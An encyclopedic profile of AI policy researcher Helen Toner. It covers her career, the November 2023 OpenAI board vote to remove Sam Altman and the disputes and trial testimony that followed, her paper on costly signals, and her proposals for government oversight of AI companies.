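# Helen Toner on AI company self-governance, the OpenAI board vote and China's AI

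## Toner's career and the vote to remove Sam Altman, up to November 2023

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on AI policy and national security. She helped found and now leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group established in 2019 at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. From 2021 to 2023 she sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In November 2023 she and three other directors voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him, and Toner was leaving the board.

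Toner is best known for the vote to remove Altman, which is still disputed. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took the company to trial in 2026 over its change from a charity to a business, and the jury heard from both Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors who voted to remove Altman (Fortune, 2026). Toner has also testified to Congress several times, and she writes about what governments should require of AI companies and how strong China's AI really is.

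Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Self-governance means an AI company controlling its own risks through its board, policies and promises, with no binding outside oversight. OpenAI's board had unusually strong powers of this kind, at least on paper, so people on all sides of the self-governance debate keep returning to what happened when four directors used them.

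### Career

Toner studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne and later earned a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, according to CSET. She worked first at GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. As a senior research analyst there, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI.

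She turned to AI around 2016, while living in San Francisco. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, she remembered feeling late because the surge in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, had begun in 2012. Her interest came from a fairly general argument that big new technologies tend to remake societies, often for better and for worse at once. It seemed plausible to her that AI would do so within a couple of decades, and that was enough to justify preparing. She told the host, Nathan Labenz, that she had never started from the view that AI was definitely going to kill everyone.

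In 2018 she and 25 others co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, governments and others might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and political manipulation. She also spent time that year in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI.

Toner joined CSET in 2019. She told CSET in an interview that policymakers then lacked independent, technically informed analysis of AI and other new technologies, and that the group set out to supply it. In a Fast Company interview that CSET excerpted, she said the group has about 50 people, including a data team that works alongside the analysts. CSET takes no institutional position, so its researchers can and do disagree in public. Toner was director of strategy for much of this time and also ran a multimillion-dollar technical grant program. According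 to CSET's announcement, she replaced Dewey Murdick and became interim executive director on September 2, 2025. CSET still called her interim executive director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, but had dropped "interim" by August.

Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021. By then the company was selling access to GPT-3, an early large language model, and had taken $1 billion from Microsoft. She told Labenz her guess was that OpenAI asked her because she had several years in AI policy when few people did, knew something about China and national security, and had taken the idea of AGI seriously for years, which was rare. She recalled that when OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI, most machine learning researchers did not discuss the subject in polite company.

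### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission was, and is, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Training large models turned out to cost far more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the charity.

The charity's board kept control of the company, and its directors had a duty to the mission but no duty to maximize investors' returns. OpenAI warned investors that they might never make any money and that it would be wise to think of an investment as something like a donation. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out its directors, but nobody outside OpenAI's board could remove its directors. The directors chose their own successors, and a bare majority could dismiss the chief executive or a fellow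 director. Microsoft, by far the biggest investor, had no seat on the board.

The board's legal position was about as strong as a board's can be, but its practical position was a good deal weaker. Its only real powers were choosing the chief executive and choosing directors. It did not write code, run the data centers or manage anyone below the chief executive. If the directors thought the company was drifting from its mission, they could argue with Altman or fire him, but they had few options in between.

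The board had full legal control of OpenAI, but if the staff and Microsoft moved together, they could rebuild most of it elsewhere and leave the board in control of very little. The staff knew how to train the models, and other companies would gladly have hired them. Many also held stakes in the profit-making company, which a planned sale of employee shares valued at about $86 billion that autumn. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had rights to use much of the technology.

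OpenAI has since changed this arrangement. In October 2025 it finished converting its for-profit arm, a step that Musk's lawsuit sought to reverse, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the business. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

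### *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023, a few weeks before the vote, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner. It addresses a problem from international relations, which is how to tell which claims to believe when governments and companies say what they intend to do with AI. Outsiders cannot observe those intentions directly, and anyone can make a claim without meaning it.

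The three authors propose looking for costly signals. In the executive summary that CSET published, they define these as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or breaks its word. The four kinds they describe differ mainly in when the sender bears the loss.

- Tied hands: the sender makes a public commitment and pays only if it breaks it. A company that publicly promises to test its models has tied its hands, because people will hold a broken promise against it.
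- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start, whatever happens later. Examples are licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, or a large investment in facilities for testing AI.
- Installment costs: the sender commits to paying in the future. A data center operator might accept continuing checks on how it uses its AI chips, for instance.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can earn the money back, depending on how it behaves. The authors' examples include investing in models whose workings people can more easily interpret.

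The definition fits the first kind best. A sunk cost is gone even if the sender keeps its word, so it cannot serve as a penalty for lying. It makes a promise more credible because a sender who did not mean it would be less willing to spend the money. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the same four kinds, which it traces to a 2021 paper by the political scientist Kai Quek, and distinguishes more sharply between costs that give the audience information about the sender and costs that change what it is later in the sender's interest to do. Mobilizing troops in a crisis does a bit of both, since it shows resolve and puts the country in a better position to fight.

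Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, and they find two weaknesses in costly signals. First, a sacrifice that looks large today may look trivial once the sender has much more power, so a sender with bad intentions can make it, wait, and then break its word. Second, intentions change, because leaders are replaced or change their minds. Both worries apply fairly directly to AI companies. A safety promise from a small laboratory with few customers may be weak evidence of how the same laboratory will act when it has a great deal of revenue to lose.

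Most of *Decoding Intentions* concerns governments. Two of its three case studies cover military AI and official American statements about AI and democracy. The third is about companies releasing large language models and compares OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

The OpenAI example is the "system card" for GPT-4, a long document on the model's risks and OpenAI's tests of it, which the company published with the model in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner write that researchers interested in those risks received the card well. The three think it was less effective as a wider signal that OpenAI cared about safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier.

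OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview". Its other customers were already widely using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, and the authors presume that this is why OpenAI saw no need for the same detailed safety testing. But the chatbot's success alarmed the other big technology companies, which looked for ways to speed up or bypass their safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" for quicker releases. To the three authors, this looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also list complaints about copyright, the working conditions of the people who labeled training data, and how easily users got past the chatbot's safety controls. They argue more generally that actions not intended as signals can drown out deliberate ones.

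Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something about as capable. The authors class this as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited and could not expect to recover it. They argue that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more believable and showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a similar account. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said that the company had feared starting an arms race, that the delay probably gained the world a few months, and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI as a result.

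This is a reasonable reading of what Anthropic did, though it is less well supported than the GPT-4 half of the comparison. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how much a chatbot could earn. If OpenAI itself expected a low-key preview, Anthropic can hardly have known how much revenue it would give up by waiting, and a cost that a company does not foresee is weak evidence of what it wants. *Decoding Intentions* also maintains that Anthropic hoped to promote good norms in the industry and was not waiting in order to win a bigger share of the market later. That may well be true, but it is a claim about Anthropic's motives, which the signal was supposed to reveal.

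Altman objected to the paper in an email to colleagues that The New York Times saw. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. He felt that he and Toner were not "on the same page" about the damage. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies. According to a person the Times described as involved in the conversations, senior OpenAI leaders, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board.

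In the quoted lines, Altman objects to who was criticizing OpenAI and does not say the criticism was wrong. Whether he had a point depends on what one thinks the board was for. Few ordinary companies would want a director to praise a competitor in print during a federal investigation. But OpenAI's directors were responsible for a mission on behalf of humanity, which gave them a better case for speaking openly about whether the company was living up to it.

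### November 2023

The board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023 because nobody replaced the three directors who left. Three of the remaining members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, the company's president and chairman of the board. The three who did not work there were Toner; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

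Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, so all four other members had to, including Sutskever. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, Bloomberg Government reported.

On Friday, November 17, the four voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chairman. Altman learned of it on a video call around midday, and Microsoft heard only shortly before the public did. The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in him, but it gave no examples. The directors' fuller reasons came out later, and people still dispute them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had wanted to keep as president, resigned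 that day.

Talks about bringing Altman back started over the weekend and broke down. On Sunday night, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, and that OpenAI colleagues would join them.

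On Monday, November 20, with jobs at Microsoft open to nearly the whole staff, employees published a letter threatening to move there unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 people eventually signed it. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. The directors still had all their legal powers, but using them to keep Altman out would probably have left the company with almost no employees.

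Toner said a company lawyer also tried to pressure her in those days, using what she considered an intimidation tactic. Robison (2023) reported this a few weeks later in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

Reuters reported that week that staff researchers had written to the board before the vote about a possible breakthrough known as Q*. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that this was "totally false" as an explanation of the board's decision. She said the directors knew the research was under way but never received such a letter. She had not discussed it earlier because the work was still confidential.

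Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would be its chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join him. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at this stage. The change became formal on November 29, when Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman to stay.

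## What the former board members said, and how others answered, 2023 to 2026

For six months after the vote, the public had little explanation beyond the board's statement that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with it. During that time, the new board hired a law firm to find out what had happened. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner gave examples of what the old board had meant. Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition in October 2025, and in May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched recorded depositions from Toner, McCauley and Murati.

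### The WilmerHale review

A committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the November statement had accurately given the board's reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that they had also acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a loss of trust in him, and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or what it had told investors and customers. It faulted the directors for acting quickly, without warning anyone, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It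 also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last finding is narrower than it sounds, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that checks her claims one by one, takes "mandate" to mean a legal obligation. The summary also leaves open whether Altman told the directors the truth.

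OpenAI did not publish the review's full findings. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023 who has four children with Musk, testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the episode, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). In a short joint statement responding to the review, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. They added that they hoped the new board would hold the company to its mission. By then the new board had declared full confidence in Altman and given him back his seat.

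### Toner's examples

Toner's first long interview after the review appeared on The TED AI Show on May 28, 2024. She said Altman had obstructed the board for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She added that he always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident. Her case therefore depends on the incidents taken together, which makes it hard to test, though each incident can be checked separately.

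In the best-known example, Toner said the directors had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman did not deny this. In a later interview, he said ChatGPT was a low-key research release, built on a model that had been available for about eight months, and that the company had talked a lot with the board about its broader release plans. *An evaluation* accepts Toner's claim as true but does not find it clearly damning, because nobody had shown that Altman broke a rule or expectation the board had set.

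Zilis was on the board at the time, and her testimony gives the example somewhat more weight. She said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch, and that it was the first worry about Altman she raised inside OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, so she was hardly neutral, but she had also voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal that Musk was attacking and had sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal. If she remembers correctly, the directors complained about the launch well before they fell out with Altman. The launch is still weak evidence that Altman lied, but it is better evidence that he did not think his board needed to hear about a product launch.

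Toner's next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Altman legally owned it, and she said he never told the board, although he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, reports that a director found out about the arrangement by chance at a dinner party. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment in it. The company announced in April 2024 that he no longer owned it.

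*An evaluation* found no public statement in which Altman claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. The closest was his narrower claim, at a 2023 Senate hearing, that he had no equity in the company. Toner may have meant things he told the board in private, but she has not published them. But even by OpenAI's account, Altman owned a fund carrying the company's name, and the directors whose job included policing conflicts of interest did not know it.

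She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She offered no details in 2024, but later evidence gives details about the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed risky models before release. Hagey reports that in late 2022 Altman told the directors this body had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for the paperwork and found it had approved only one. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner said in her deposition that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. She also said that GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, came out in November 2023 with no review, after Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

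Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review when they had not, Futurism reported. Sutskever had included the same episode in a memo for the directors. But his deposition showed that he had heard about it from Murati, had never asked the lawyer concerned, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Both accounts of what the lawyers said therefore rely on Murati. Toner, however, can speak at first hand about what Altman told the directors.

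WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not drive the decision is compatible with all this. Toner complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, and a board can reach that conclusion without thinking any particular model is dangerous.

### The attempt to remove Toner, and the two executives

The fourth example was about Toner herself. After *Decoding Intentions* came out, she said, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. The New York Times had reported that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false". Toner gave much the same account in her deposition, naming Sutskever as the director Altman had told, according to Field and Lopatto (2026).

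McCauley's opinion mattered because removing a director, like removing Altman, took four votes. Altman could probably count on Brockman, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported Toner's removal. With their votes and his own, Altman would still have needed one more, from either McCauley or D'Angelo.

Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. A person familiar with his thinking had earlier told The New Yorker that he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. No recording or message that settles the question has become public. The directors compared notes at the time, according to several news reports. A misunderstanding about who had said what to whom is possible, but two of them, Toner and McCauley, have given consistent accounts.

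Toner also said that two executives came to the board in October 2023, told the directors that they could not trust Altman, spoke of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. She did not name them, but the depositions, *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, indicate that they were Sutskever and Murati.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said that the independent directors had asked for it, that he had recommended dismissing Altman, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

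Murati and Sutskever had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and Toner complained on the podcast that they had since played down what they told the board. Neither retracted the substance of it under oath, and Murati said the problems continued after Altman returned. Their incentives are mixed. Both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, but Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time of the vote. Sutskever also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

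Altman answered in court on May 12, 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and attributed the dispute to misunderstandings and "a big difference of opinion". Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that, when asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not.

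### "AI firms mustn't govern themselves"

Two days before the podcast appeared, Toner and McCauley published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (2024) in The Economist. In it, they generalize from OpenAI's case to the whole industry.

Toner and McCauley start from the claim that if any company could have governed itself, OpenAI could, because a charity controlled it. They had joined the board cautiously hopeful that this design might become a model for others. They argue that it failed, and that Altman's behavior undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and safety protocols. The directors tried to rescue the arrangement by dismissing him, but he was back at the company within days. They add that his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for what remained of the experiment in self-governance.

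Toner and McCauley extend their argument from OpenAI to other frontier AI companies because all of them face enormous pressure to make a profit. When profit and the public good conflict, nobody outside the company can enforce a voluntary structure. OpenAI's structure was the best built to resist that pressure and it gave way, so weaker ones probably will too. Toner and McCauley conclude that governments must take an active part in regulation, but warn that badly made rules could burden small companies or end up serving the large ones.

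The argument is good if OpenAI was the best case, but that is doubtful because its board depended so much on the staff and Microsoft. A company with a larger board and less dependence on a single partner might resist pressure for longer.

The article's two explanations for the failure are also in tension. If the trouble was one dishonest man, the lesson might be just to hire someone else. Toner and McCauley reasonably answer that oversight is worth little if it works only when the chief executive is candid. Microsoft's offer of jobs to the whole staff would also have helped an honest chief executive just as much. One failure does not prove that self-governance always fails, but the article's argument depends only on the weaker claim that the public cannot rely on it.

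Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine within days. They rejected the former directors' account and pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal, and said they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They added that OpenAI supported effective regulation. Most of the reply is about Altman, and it barely addresses the argument that companies in general need outside oversight. Their six months with him began after he had won his dispute with the old board, so their experience is limited evidence of how he had treated that board.

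### The talk of a merger with Anthropic

Sutskever said in his deposition that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and having Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. None of the former directors had volunteered this. Sutskever said he opposed the idea. He recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. He said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

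Toner disputed this on X. She wrote that she had not arranged the call, and she disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. Field and Lopatto reported that in the deposition played to the jury, she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The board had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI.

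Toner could consider a merger without supporting it, so her two statements are compatible, and her version differs less from Sutskever's than it first seemed to. But the episode helped her critics, because she had praised Anthropic's restraint in print a few weeks earlier and was now willing to discuss putting its chief executive in charge.

### The verdict and the restructuring

Musk brought two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and asked the court to make the defendants give OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion. His lawyers used the former directors mainly to attack Altman's credibility. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Lopatto, who followed the trial for The Verge, thought McCauley's testimony on profit incentives had little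 to do with what anyone had promised Musk when he donated.

On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the court was never asked to decide whether Altman had lied to his board or deserved to lose his job.

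The jury also heard a lot about OpenAI's 2025 conversion, which turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit) and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, along with a stake that OpenAI's lawyers valued at about $200 billion.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up a lot in this deal and an earlier one with Microsoft without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's expert, John Coates of Harvard Law School, stressed how rare it was for a charity to turn $60 million into $200 billion. Both may be right, but the argument in The Economist depends less on the size of the endowment than on whether the nonprofit's directors would ever again overrule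 the business, which neither expert could settle.

### Criticism of the board and of Toner

Almost everyone, including people with a low opinion of Altman, agrees that the board handled the dismissal badly. When questioned about the process, Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Murati said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. The journalist Kara Swisher was harsher. She wrote of the board's "cloddery" and said it had no good reason to doubt Altman's candor. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who quotes her in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, thinks later evidence has vindicated the directors' doubts about his candor.

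Toner says the board had to act in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine it if he had known. Sutskever independently gave the same reason for keeping his memo from Altman. He thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The following five days suggest that this fear was reasonable. It explains why the directors did not warn Altman, but it does not explain why they checked so little.

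Sutskever's memo named people the directors might want to talk to, and he knew of no attempt to reach them. It also included a story that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. Toner repeated a version of the story on the podcast. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denied it and said he had only asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

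According to Hagey, the directors stayed silent after the announcement because they felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied much of their evidence. Keeping the decision secret from Altman doesn't explain the silence, since he already knew by then. The directors had just made Murati interim chief executive, and she was soon pressing them in front of the staff for an explanation. Protecting her as a source was honorable, but it left the board with no case to present to employees.

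Other critics say effective altruism was the true motive for the vote. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about catastrophes from AI. Toner had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, both closely tied to the movement, and McCauley had served on the board of one of its main charities. Within days of the vote, Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, blamed the directors' attachment to the movement. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also brought out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario.

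This does not fit the evidence well as an explanation of why the board acted. Sutskever, who was not part of the movement, had long been considering Altman's removal and wrote the case for it. He said he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". WilmerHale found no safety motive, and Shear, the second interim chief executive, said at the time that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

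Toner's beliefs may have mattered more to what she was willing to risk. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, she told them, as Sutskever recalled, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Her remark had some basis in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI first. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was plainly wrong that weekend. It must have been alarming for employees with their savings in the company to hear this from a director.

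The most personal charge against Toner is that she had a conflict of interest, because she voted to dismiss Altman while he was trying to remove her from the board. She has said that the directors were already seriously discussing his removal when he began. She held no shares, and she lost her seat anyway. Removing her would not by itself have saved Altman, because McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever would still have been a majority of a five-member board. But replacing her with someone friendly to him could have, which gave all four a reason to act quickly. Sutskever voted with her even though he thought her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish.

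## What Toner wants governments to require of AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Toner and McCauley had argued in The Economist that governments must regulate AI companies. On September 17, 2024, Toner (2024) told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what she thought the rules should contain. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) also lists Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, among the witnesses.

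### The 2024 testimony

Toner's main message was that Washington misunderstood what the leading AI companies were trying to do. Scientists and engineers at those companies treated AGI as a serious goal, while people in policy debates often treated it as science fiction or a marketing ploy. Many of the scientists and engineers thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought one to three. Many of them also believed it could be incredibly dangerous, and Toner found it jarring how little their approach to safety reflected that.

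She blamed the state of the science and the pressure to compete. Researchers had no agreed way to measure how capable or risky a model was, and she called their safety methods "bandaids" that would probably fail as models improved. The companies also needed billions of dollars from investors and had to beat their competitors to market. She said some of them did only as much safety work as they could fit in before the launch date, when they should have waited until the model met a clear safety standard. She had learned on OpenAI's board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

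She described her recommendations as light-touch. Each responds to a particular problem:

- Transparency requirements: companies know far more about their models than the government does. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to report on their training data, tests, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents.
- Research on measurement and safety: nobody can reliably compare models or assess their risks. Agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would fund the science.
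- Third-party audits: lawmakers have to take companies at their word. Independent auditors, whom a federal authority could license, would check confidential information without making it public.
- Whistleblower protection: existing law does not cover many safety concerns, because risky conduct in AI is often legal. Employees would get clear legal channels for raising them.
- Technical staff for government: agencies cannot do much with information they do not understand. Congress would simplify federal hiring and fund the agencies properly.
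- Clearer liability: developers may take too little care if nobody knows who pays for the harm their products cause.
- Groundwork for stricter oversight: nobody knows how fast AI will advance. Toner pointed to "if-then commitments", in which a company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, it will adopt certain safeguards.

Little on this list, apart from the last item, would stop a company from building anything. That seems mild next to the danger she described. A senator who believed companies might lose control of systems smarter than people could fairly ask how a reporting rule would prevent it. Toner argued that a government without information cannot tell when it needs stronger rules, and that reporting would prepare it to act quickly.

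### Planning without a forecast

Toner prefers adaptable rules partly because AI is so hard to predict. In her TED talk that spring, *How to Govern AI* (2024), she said that even experts do not understand the technology well. The Wright brothers knew what it meant to fly before they knew how to build a plane, but AI researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, so they disagree about where the technology is going. When they look inside a neural network, they find billions of numbers, and they have only begun to work out what those numbers do. According to CSET's summary, Toner concluded that this incomplete understanding should not keep governments from acting. She also told the audience not to be intimidated by the people who build AI.

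In April 2025 Toner started a newsletter called Rising Tide with *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), an essay about forecasts of human-level AI. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought such systems might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and people with "long timelines" saw no sign of them in the next 30. If the second group was right, preparing early was a waste of time. By 2025, forecasts from industry leaders and well-known skeptics ranged from about three years to 20, so many of the skeptics now held views that would once have counted as short timelines. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

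A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that only people in tech circles had come to expect human-level AI soon. A room of computational physicists had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. The commenter was probably right about the physicists, but Toner's argument does not require everyone to agree. If there is a reasonable chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and the preparations take years, it makes sense to start them now.

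### Adaptation buffers

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, another essay from that April, is about people who would use AI to hack infrastructure or make biological weapons. She agrees that advanced AI could make such attacks much easier and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she denies that the only answer is to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had defended that strategy. They wanted governments and companies to track advanced chips, lock down dangerous models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and build in safeguards against misuse.

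She objects that matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper, even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year. Something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. Regulators can watch the frontier by watching a few enormous clusters, but to control a fixed ability they would eventually have to watch almost everyone. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least partly enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

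Toner wants governments to prepare during the time before a dangerous AI ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. If a new frontier model could help an unskilled person attack a power grid, and a freely available model could do the same two years later, she would have the government spend those two years warning utilities and helping them rework their security, encouraging companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery from a successful attack. If tests revealed the ability six months before it fully arrived, and developers delayed the open release by another six months, the utilities would have three years. Toner supports both measures, so she accepts a little nonproliferation as long as it is temporary.

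Others had already proposed adaptation as a strategy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as more developers build them, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution cited Toner's version of the strategy as a sign that she is not "especially hawkish" on most AI safety issues.

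The most serious problem with the idea is that the buffer may end before defenders are ready. A utility may take years to replace old equipment, while a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner admits that if several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances." Readers of her essay asked why governments should not slow AI down instead, and worried that nobody could reverse the spread of a dangerous model. The buffer's short length is a weak argument for permanent nonproliferation, since rapid progress weakens those controls too. It is a better argument for slowing frontier AI development, which would give defenders more time against every threat.

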